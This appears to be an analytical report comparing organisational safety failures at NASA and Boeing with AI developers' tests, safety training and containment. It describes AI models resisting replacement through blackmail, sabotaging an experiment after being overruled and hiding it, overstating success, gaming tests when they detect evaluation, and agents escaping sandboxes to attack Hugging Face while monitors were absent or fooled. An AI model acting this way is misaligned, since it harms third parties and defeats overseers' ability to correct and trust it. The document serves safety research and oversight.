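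NASA had known about the foam for years. According to Sedlar and colleagues, who cite the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions. NASA originally classed this as an in-flight anomaly. After a large piece struck a booster on a flight in October 2002, only months before the accident, NASA downgraded the problem to an "action item". It told engineers to study the problem, but their deadline was extended until after Columbia's launch.

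NASA had some reason to become less worried about foam. The engineer in the earlier example, who started at 50%, would put the chance that a fall is fatal at about 3% after 30 harmless ones. But that is still far too high a risk for a crew, and the calculation treats every piece of foam as equally dangerous. A long record of small pieces is little evidence of what a large one would do if it hit a vulnerable part of the wing at high speed. After the accident, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a wing panel, and it made a hole about 16 inches across. NASA could have learned more from running this one test beforehand than from its whole flight record, just as a flight simulation could have saved Ariane 5.

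The shuttle's reporting system was also falsely reassuring. Sedlar and colleagues describe an analysis of the anomalies that NASA recorded before and after each accident. Reports declined as successful missions accumulated, and the analysts suspected that people had stopped reporting familiar problems instead of solving them. The decline alone doesn't show this, since fixing faults would also reduce the number of reports. Investigators can tell the difference by checking whether a problem still occurs after the reports stop or its classification changes, and the shuttle was still shedding foam.

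The Columbia accident suggests that an organisation can correct the assumption that failed while keeping the reasoning that had protected it from doubt. After Challenger, NASA knew that damaged O-rings were dangerous, and no redesigned booster joint ever destroyed a shuttle. But NASA had not learned to treat other unexpected damage as a warning. The Columbia investigation board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. It found, for instance, that safety staff still relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check.

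The reforms may have made the shuttle safer. NASA lost one shuttle in the first 25 flights and one in the next 88, which is consistent with a large improvement in safety or with none.

### The 737 MAX and the assumption about pilots

Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737 when it decided to give the aircraft larger engines. Airbus had announced a competing model, and modifying the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. It also spared airlines the cost of simulator training for their pilots. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. According to Barkett and colleagues, MCAS began as a minor system for rare situations when the nose pointed steeply upwards. Boeing then expanded the system's authority and made it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

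In its safety argument, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault in the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, and deal with it within about four seconds. This may have seemed reasonable for the original MCAS, which could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS could also work at low speeds, but kept the assumption.

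There was evidence against this assumption. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that in 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that Boeing's later simulator tests had examined how pilots reacted when the stabiliser moved, but had not simulated the faulty sensor that would cause the movement. In real flight, a faulty sensor also made the control column shake and produced warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to identify the problem while all this was happening and MCAS kept reactivating after they corrected the stabiliser.

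On 28 October 2018, the pilots of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia had a shaking control column and a problem with the stabiliser. They switched off the stabiliser's electric controls and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out both problems, so the maintenance staff did not know how serious the fault was. The same aircraft took off the next morning with a different crew and crashed, killing 189 people.

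Boeing did not revise its assumption after the first crash either. Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots of the existing procedure, and Boeing began work on new software while the aircraft kept flying. The reminder could help only if pilots could carry out the procedure in time. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more such crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft only after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

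Barkett and colleagues use this case mainly to show how independent oversight eroded. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and FAA managers overruled their own engineers. Better oversight might well have exposed the assumption about pilots. But that assumption began as a belief about a familiar aircraft, not as an accepted violation of a rule, and Boeing kept relying on it after making MCAS more powerful. In this respect, the case supports requiring new evidence after a change more than it supports the idea of normalised deviance. The four months between the crashes are a better example of an organisation accepting a danger it already knew about.

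### Industries that revise their practice before a disaster

The Lion Air crew's incomplete log entry shows why it matters where a near miss is reported and who reads the report. The American aviation industry had learned this in 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington because of a misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

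The FAA and NASA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected reports since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report a mistake or a hazard before it hurts someone. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA waives the penalty for most unintentional violations reported within ten days. Analysts can phone the person for details before removing the name, and they send out alerts about hazards. Barkett and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI, which they describe as anonymous. The aviation system is confidential, which is an advantage because analysts can't ask an anonymous person questions.

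Voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people didn't report it. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so it is difficult to tell how much reporting contributed. The reporting system was also poorly suited to catching the flaw in MCAS before the first crash, because Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manuals and pilots were unlikely to report doubts about software they didn't know existed.

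Some organisations make this sort of attention part of their daily work. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. These seemed to have far fewer accidents than would be expected from the work they did, and researchers came to call them high-reliability organisations. On a carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has the authority and duty to stop a landing that looks dangerous. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later described such organisations as preoccupied with failure, because their members treat a small error as a possible sign of a larger fault. Other industries have tried to borrow from them. For instance, *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* (Serou, Sahota and colleagues, 2021)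 reviewed learning tools that healthcare could adapt.

These organisations have several advantages that NASA lacked. A carrier crew handles so many landings that it gets constant practice and quick feedback. People on the deck may die if they ignore a problem, so managers do not need to persuade them to take it seriously. Perhaps most importantly, stopping causes little disruption. If a sailor waves off an aircraft unnecessarily, the pilot flies round and tries again a few minutes later. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had to ask for a delay of at least several hours and defend the request in front of senior managers. An organisation that wants people to stop work on a suspicion has to make sure that false alarms cause little trouble, both for itself and for the person who raises them.

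Research on high-reliability organisations has the opposite selection problem to accident studies. Researchers chose these organisations for their good records, and some good records are partly luck. In 1993 the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's control of nuclear weapons. It had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, but he found a long series of near misses. The studies of aircraft carriers still usefully describe how people can notice trouble early, but they don't prove that copying these habits will make another organisation as safe.

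### How AI development differs

NASA flew much the same shuttle for 30 years, so a lesson from 1986 could still have protected a crew in 2003. AI developers replace their models every few months, so what they learn about one model's faults may soon be out of date, even if their caution takes several years to fade, as it might at a drug company. General lessons, such as retesting a safeguard whenever a system becomes more powerful, should last longer than a patch for one behaviour.

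Running many trials also helps AI developers learn from near misses. A developer can restart an agent from the moment before a near miss and run it again many times, whereas NASA could not fly the same mission 1,000 times to find out how often falling foam would hit the wing. Suppose the developer reruns the failed file transfer 1,000 times with a working test server, and the file gets out in 400 of the runs. The developer should then treat the original event as having had a 40% chance of an escape. This would be a good defence against the mistake that Dillon and Tinsley found, which is judging a decision by the one outcome that happened to occur. The 40% would be an estimate, because a reconstructed environment is never quite the same as the original, as OpenAI found with its own replays.

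An AI developer can keep a complete log of an agent's actions, whereas a pilot's report depends on memory. But an airliner crash is public, and independent investigators publish what they find, while an AI developer can often decide for itself which incidents to record and whether to tell anyone. Other developers may then repeat a mistake that one of them has already survived, as TWA repeated another airline's mistake in 1974.

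It is also less clear what should count as an incident. Barkett and colleagues point out that an engineer can inspect an O-ring and measure the erosion, but often can't say whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly. Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide which of a million runs deserve attention. A developer could, for example, count every run in which an agent would have caused harm if one outside condition had been different. It should set the definition before looking at the logs and apply it to each new model. Otherwise people may stop counting behaviour that has become familiar, just as NASA downgraded foam loss.

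## Whether safety training and tests built for chatbots carried over to agents

Anthropic mostly used conversations to train its Claude 4 models to be helpful, honest and harmless. When it gave the models simulated email accounts and a motive to misuse them, some resorted to blackmail. Anthropic then looked for the cause and tried several fixes. Its results are unusually detailed evidence on whether safety training for chatbots also works for agents.

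### The blackmail test

Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's description of this test, in which the model works for a fictional organisation and reads its emails. Some emails imply that the model will soon go offline and a new system will replace it, and others imply that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object to it openly, or threaten to reveal the affair. Anthropic tested 16 models, and Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time.

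Anthropic calls this agentic misalignment, meaning that a model working as an agent pursues its own aim against the wishes of the people it works for. The test is a honeypot, because its designers gave the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The 96% figure shows that conversational training had left a large gap, since even ordinary ethical standards rule out blackmail. It does not estimate how often Opus 4 would blackmail anyone in ordinary use, where such opportunities are rare.

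### Why conversational training was not enough

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the bad behaviour: the safety training might have rewarded it by accident, training on other kinds of task might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving the model to behave as it had learned to in pretraining. They concluded that this gap in the safety training was largely responsible. The blackmail scenario resembles the start of a dramatic story, and a model trained on a lot of science fiction has learned something about how AIs in such stories usually behave.

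Researchers ran a scaled-down version of Anthropic's post-training on a small model, focusing on the safety data. The misalignment rate fell only slightly and levelled off early, so more of the same training probably wouldn't have solved the problem. But because the rate did fall, the safety data probably wasn't teaching the model to misbehave.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This suggests that the conversational training had partly carried over, in that the model had learned how Claude behaves but did not always treat the AI in the scenario as Claude.

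Their evidence against the second explanation is weaker. The scaled-down run focused on safety data, and their later reinforcement learning runs used only environments that target harmlessness. These runs could not show much about what happens when a developer rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks, so that kind of training may still have contributed.

### What repaired the behaviour

The obvious fix was to train the model on situations like the test. Anthropic generated thousands of them and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation, but this had surprisingly little effect.

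| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Resisting them and explaining why (about 30 million tokens) | About 3% |
| The same, with more data (about 85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advising people who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite of the answers | 19% |

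A token is a word or part of a word. The rates are averages over three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime), so they are not comparable with the 96% for Opus 4. The figure of about 1% for the advice data follows from the effect Kutasov and colleagues report for removing the rewrite, although they write in their introduction that this data reduced the rate to zero.

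The result for the advice data is the most interesting because that data consists only of conversations. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to take larger actions without human approval. Claude discusses the problem but takes no action. Training on such conversations worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times larger that closely resembled the tests. Conversational training can therefore carry over to agents, and the earlier failure can't have been due to the format alone. The quality of the answers mattered most. In the final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on the advice data was hardly better than no extra training.

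The preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, which predicts which answers people would prefer, also failed to carry over to agents. Kutasov and colleagues tried using it to select the best honeypot transcripts, but this worked even worse than keeping the transcripts in which the model behaved well. They think the preference model, like Claude, was a poor judge of what an agent should do in these situations. A developer that used it to score agents would have trained them towards an unreliable standard.

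Training on situations close to the test lowered the blackmail rate but did not improve results on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on artificial honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A fix like this can be worse than no fix, because the test no longer reveals the problem.

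Training data that didn't resemble the test also helped. In one set of experiments, documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a small model, the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic also added descriptions of tools to some of its conversational training, although the model never needed to use them. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect of this change substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they present the result, so the smaller claim is safer.

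### Whether the repair became a new assumption

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Kutasov and colleagues. They warn against assuming that a model with such a score is safe to use as an agent, which a developer could easily do. Their auditing can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action in some situation they haven't tested, and they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models. They also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

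The test is also now famous, and later models could have been trained on discussion of it, which makes their perfect scores somewhat less informative. The models in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments could not have been, because Anthropic pretrained them before publishing the scenario.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues from Anthropic and elsewhere (2026) looked for other failures by using an automated auditor to place models from six developers in simulated jobs. They found models secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later results, and coaching people to disclose confidential information.

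In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on welfare grounds, but the project lead has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a crucial file with zeros, reported that the experiment had succeeded, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked directly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did.

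The five Claude models in this scenario, which ranged from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, interfered without permission in 39 of 100 runs but told the team every time. Anthropic's training seems to have made them honest about overriding their instructions without reliably stopping them from doing it. An operator can't rely on an agent that puts experiments on hold whenever it disagrees with them, though some people might approve when the experiment is questionable and the agent says what it did.

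The fraud scenario is closer to what conversational safety training was meant to prevent. A founder who is closing his company asks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy up a spreadsheet by removing a payment to himself, which he calls outdated. The model removes it, although it has already read a note in which a lawyer tells him not to send investors any figures without her approval. Later it refuses to rewrite board minutes to suggest that the board approved the payment. In a chat, users usually have to describe a harmful task to get help with it. Here the evidence of harm is spread across several files, and the model refuses only when the request itself is obviously dishonest.

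These results don't show how often agents misbehave. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, and they developed the sabotage scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also ran each model only 20 times. By the calculation behind the rule of three, a model that never interfered secretly in those runs could still do so up to about 14% of the time in this scenario.

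In September 2026, Anthropic assessed a more serious failure, four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Some of these models came after Opus 4.5, so Anthropic had presumably trained them with the improved methods. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It found that the models had pursued their task recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

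Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before release and had described them in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Its tests had not included a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. The assumption that its audit would reveal severe misalignment had therefore not been tested in this kind of situation. Kutasov and colleagues had clearly stated the limits of their repair in May, so Anthropic had them in writing, but its release process still relied on an audit with the same limits.

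Since then, Anthropic has built tests that recreate parts of the incidents. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5, the model it was most concerned about, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30% of runs, but only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is therefore not clear evidence of improvement, because their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse than in the test.

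Tests based on past incidents can still be useful. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures and found that improvements on them also led to safer behaviour in actual use. However, Anthropic expects that other gaps remain in its own tests.

### How evaluation awareness weakens a passed test

A passed test is weaker evidence if the model recognised it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs it believes are tests and 20% of runs it believes are real. If it recognises 80% of tests, the developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5.6%. If it mistakes 10% of real work for a test, the rate in actual use will be 18.2%. If the next model has the same two misbehaviour rates but recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 2.9%. The developer will think it has halved the problem, although the model's behaviour in actual use has not improved.

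*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment, reported by Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. Researchers suppressed some of the model's internal signals, including ones associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. Training on artificial honeypots may have partly taught this model to recognise honeypots, which would help explain why it passed the blackmail test but did worse elsewhere.

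Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from almost nothing to nearly the level of American ones. Anthropic's audits also show a rise. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge using readings of the model's internal state linked awareness of a test to something the model did in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43% to correct the audit's results.

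A small outside experiment on a related model shows how this could be measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with or without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single environment, so peralice rightly calls it tentative. But if the result holds up, a correction that worked for Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong for its immediate successor.

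OpenAI found a distortion in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behavior in a safety test and in similar situations in actual use, and all six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that success rates in the test, which measured whether agents respected warnings, were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower than in comparable sessions with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. It also reports that, depending on the model, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

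Hsu and Arnesen think the models often misunderstood the test's purpose. Some guessed that it tested whether they would resist prompt injection, so an unexpected warning might be an attacker's trick that they should ignore. Models that made this guess succeeded 22.8% of the time, whereas those that correctly guessed the purpose succeeded 61.3% of the time. This 38.5-point difference is about as large as the largest gap between the test and real use, so misunderstanding could account for much of that gap. In an experiment that supports this explanation, telling the models that they were in a test had no significant effect, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their success rates substantially in opposite directions. However, the real sessions matched the test only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

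OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) that evaluation awareness can make misbehaviour look more or less common than it is. Newer models are better at noticing artificial data and obstacles that look designed to provoke them, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look fake to the next. The realism of a test is therefore also a safety assumption, and it can stop being true even if the developer doesn't change the test.

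Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 Risk Report, considers it possible that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which would affect the capability thresholds in a safety framework as well as the tests of behaviour.

### Whether written reasoning is still a reliable guide

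Researchers often detect evaluation awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This works only if the reasoning is readable and reflects what drives the model's behaviour. The Claude incidents show that a model's reasoning can be readable and still not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the model's actions. Anthropic then reran the model from points partway through the incident, with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, which saw each piece of evidence separately, were much more likely to think the system was real. Anthropic now says it should not have made such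 strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's statements.

A monitor can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated. It caught the other incidents in the test, and other monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Reading the reasoning is therefore still useful, but the developer also needs an independent check on what the model is doing.

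Whether models can deliberately disguise their reasoning is a separate issue. In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam describes an OpenAI-led study which found that 13 models had little ability to change how they reasoned when researchers told them to. This is reassuring about those models, but the study predates GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's later flagship, so it doesn't show how readable Astra's reasoning is. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to an outside check of the broader assumption that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". A team from Apollo Research will spend four months at the company assessing several claims, including this one.

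### How much carried over

There is a good case that most of the safety training carried over to agents. Agents now do a lot of real work, and severe misbehaviour seems to be uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found that coding agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of sessions and severely overstated their success in about 2%, though the two groups may overlap. OpenAI's models respected warnings more often in real use than in its test. Even in the Claude incidents, which happened without the usual safeguards, the models kept to their assigned task and did not try to hide what they had done. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic's advice data also shows that a model can learn principles in conversation and apply them when it has tools.

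Defenders of the older methods can add that the worst results come from honeypots, which researchers design to produce failures. A chatbot also gives bad answers if enough people try to provoke it, and few people conclude from this that its training failed.

This argument is convincing about ordinary tasks, but at a rate of 2%, someone who runs ten sessions a day would meet each kind of severe misbehaviour about once in a working week. In some of Zhang's examples, an agent added code to a project's main version without permission, or decided that it should not disable a test and then disabled it. Similar failures of restraint by agents trying to finish a task occurred in the Claude incidents and with OpenAI's long-running model. Conversational training gave models little practice at restraint, because a chatbot that can't do something usually has no other way to try.

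A general sense of how to behave carried over best, especially when the training explained the reasons for it. Models also mostly remained open about their actions, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as a clear exception. Training on examples of good behaviour without reasons carried over poorly, as did Anthropic's older method of scoring answers. Restraint when a model met an obstacle carried over least reliably, but reinforcement learning on tasks may have weakened that restraint, so the conversational training may not be the only cause.

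The results also differ greatly between developers. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on reward hacking tests run by Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rates show that developers can build models that cheat much less than the worst ones do. But peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 may cheat less when it knows it is in a test, so the 4.1% could understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

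Nobody has yet measured how often agents fail in the rare situations that would do the most harm. Developers have tried to get closer by replaying real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes testing how a new model continues the beginnings of real conversations, with identifying details removed. This is much less artificial than using invented scenarios, but OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages. If a product handled 100 million messages a day, a fault could occur almost 500 times a day and remain below that limit.

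The method also depends on having recent records of real use. Old chats contain few of the situations that agents now face, so they would be a poor sample of the behaviour that most needs testing. Outside evaluators generally can't get recent records because, as OpenAI points out, real conversations are private and developers usually can't share them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one way round this. The research group's staff will spend six weeks inside OpenAI examining how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

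## Whether developers noticed failing containment assumptions in time

A developer that tests a capable model usually assumes the model can't leave the test environment, and that somebody will notice and stop it if it does. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both discovered they had been wrong about this. Both have since published fairly frank accounts, so readers can compare the date someone first had evidence of a failure with the date someone acted on it.

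A long gap may be innocent if nobody could reasonably have understood the evidence at the time. It may also be due to drift, if people saw the evidence but had come to tolerate such problems because nothing bad had followed. If the gap was short, the company's correction process probably worked as intended. Dates can sometimes rule out ignorance, but they can't prove drift, because that depends on what people were thinking.

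### What OpenAI assumed about its tests

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes without direct internet access and switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still get software packages from a service OpenAI hosted internally. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and assumed that agents would not reach the internet or contact agents working on other tasks.

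Both assumptions failed. Agents got onto the internet on 8 July 2026, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to their tasks. One of three outside investigators, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unapproved message board that week. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

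OpenAI was also relying on agents to stop when they couldn't do a task. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym had said that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had the results it needed to count the unsolved tasks before the incident, but it seems to have counted them only afterward.

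### Six weeks of warnings

The dates in OpenAI's technical report on the incident show how many chances the company had to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI saw | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using the board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
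| 4–5 July | Agents had caused an outage and taken administrator control of the software service | Rebuilt the service and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | Another security alert | Stopped the test and traced the attack to its own agents |

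Ignorance of the software flaws that the agents used explains only part of what happened. Nobody had known about the flaws, so OpenAI could not have listed them in advance, and one of the investigators calls the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI could see that agents were getting out without knowing how they did it, and a team there had seen this about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

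The information seems to have been lost twice. The team's observation in May did not lead to an effective response. Then responders traced the June alert to agents using a message board, but eight days later the leaders in charge of detection and response were unaware of the board. This looks like what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding anything.

It is harder to tell whether there was also drift, because OpenAI gives no reason for the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. The on-call staff may have become used to strange behaviour from agents. They may also have believed that the sandbox was holding and that the agents' attacks were a normal part of a hacking test. An alert that would be alarming anywhere else is ambiguous in such a test, so the decision to continue could have been an honest mistake.

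OpenAI repaired the service quickly in July, but the repair was too narrow. OpenAI blocked the known route to administrator control, removed the exposed credentials and resumed testing two days after opening the incident. A day later, agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI had good evidence that it had closed the first route, but very little that agents that had already searched for weeks would not find another.

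OpenAI also had a warning from elsewhere in the company, where a long-running model had got around a sandbox. OpenAI paused that model and built a monitor, probably before the attack on Hugging Face, since it reported on 20 July that access to the model had been back for several weeks. It had therefore revised its assumption about sandboxes for one model's everyday work but not for OpenAI's hacking tests. NASA made a similar mistake when it revised its argument for the shuttle's nozzle joint but not its argument for the field joints.

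OpenAI judged the early warnings differently in two documents published the same day. It writes in its summary that some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report it writes only that they "could have".

### Tracing the attack to OpenAI

Hugging Face said on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it didn't know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day and asked about its own data. OpenAI already knew that agents in a hacking test had recently taken control of one of its internal services, so it had reason to ask whether the attacker was one of its own agents. It publicly took responsibility on 21 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

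A delay of three days is short for an investigation of this kind, and it did Hugging Face little further harm because the intrusion had ended by 13 July. The delay may have harmed OpenAI more, because on 19 July agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion through an alert about this internal activity, not through Hugging Face's announcement.

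### Why the monitors were not watching

Before the incident, OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. They covered many of its frontier training runs and most use of coding agents by its staff, but not these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the workloads it considered riskiest because they combined advanced models with access to tools and sensitive systems.

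That was a sensible use of a limited budget if the sandbox worked, because a sealed test would need less watching than an agent with access to company systems. But if OpenAI left the tests unmonitored because it trusted the sandbox, the two safeguards were not independent, since wrongly trusting the sandbox also meant going without monitoring. Rasmussen's warning about layers of defence applies here, even though this failure did not require a safety margin to shrink over time.

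OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had improved its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. An alert also helps only if people act on it, and OpenAI let the test continue after receiving an alert two weeks before the attack.

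Another finding depends less on hindsight. When OpenAI repeated versions of the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its products, it found that the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had good reason to switch off the filters that block hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. It is less clear why the agents also had to work without the fuller instructions about staying within bounds. A developer should usually be able to tell an agent which systems it may attack and still measure how well it attacks them.

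### The pause and the new monitoring

After tracing the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a limited, more secure version fairly quickly, then reviewed each use separately. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

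Monitoring is now compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much compute as the monitored models use for inference (running the models rather than training them). The amount varies a lot between workloads, but it helps explain why a company might have left some unmonitored.

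OpenAI also now expects responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the test continued although responders had found agents misusing the network. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, whereas the Challenger engineers were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the pause as longstanding company policy. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* quotes him writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI also had evidence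 that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which its safety framework required a pause.

The dates suggest that the attack mattered more than this statement implies. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August. If the two weeks were already over, the pause began by 4 August, at least three days before OpenAI concluded that Astra might be at the Critical level. This isn't conclusive, because OpenAI may have had preliminary evidence earlier. In either case, it gave up valuable training time, which is evidence that it could correct itself even when this required a sacrifice. But the correction came after another company had been attacked, so iterative deployment did not provide the early warning it should.

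OpenAI then tested whether its models had improved. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a simulated test, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, that gave models a tempting opportunity to attack surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted this out-of-scope access in 56% of cases. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

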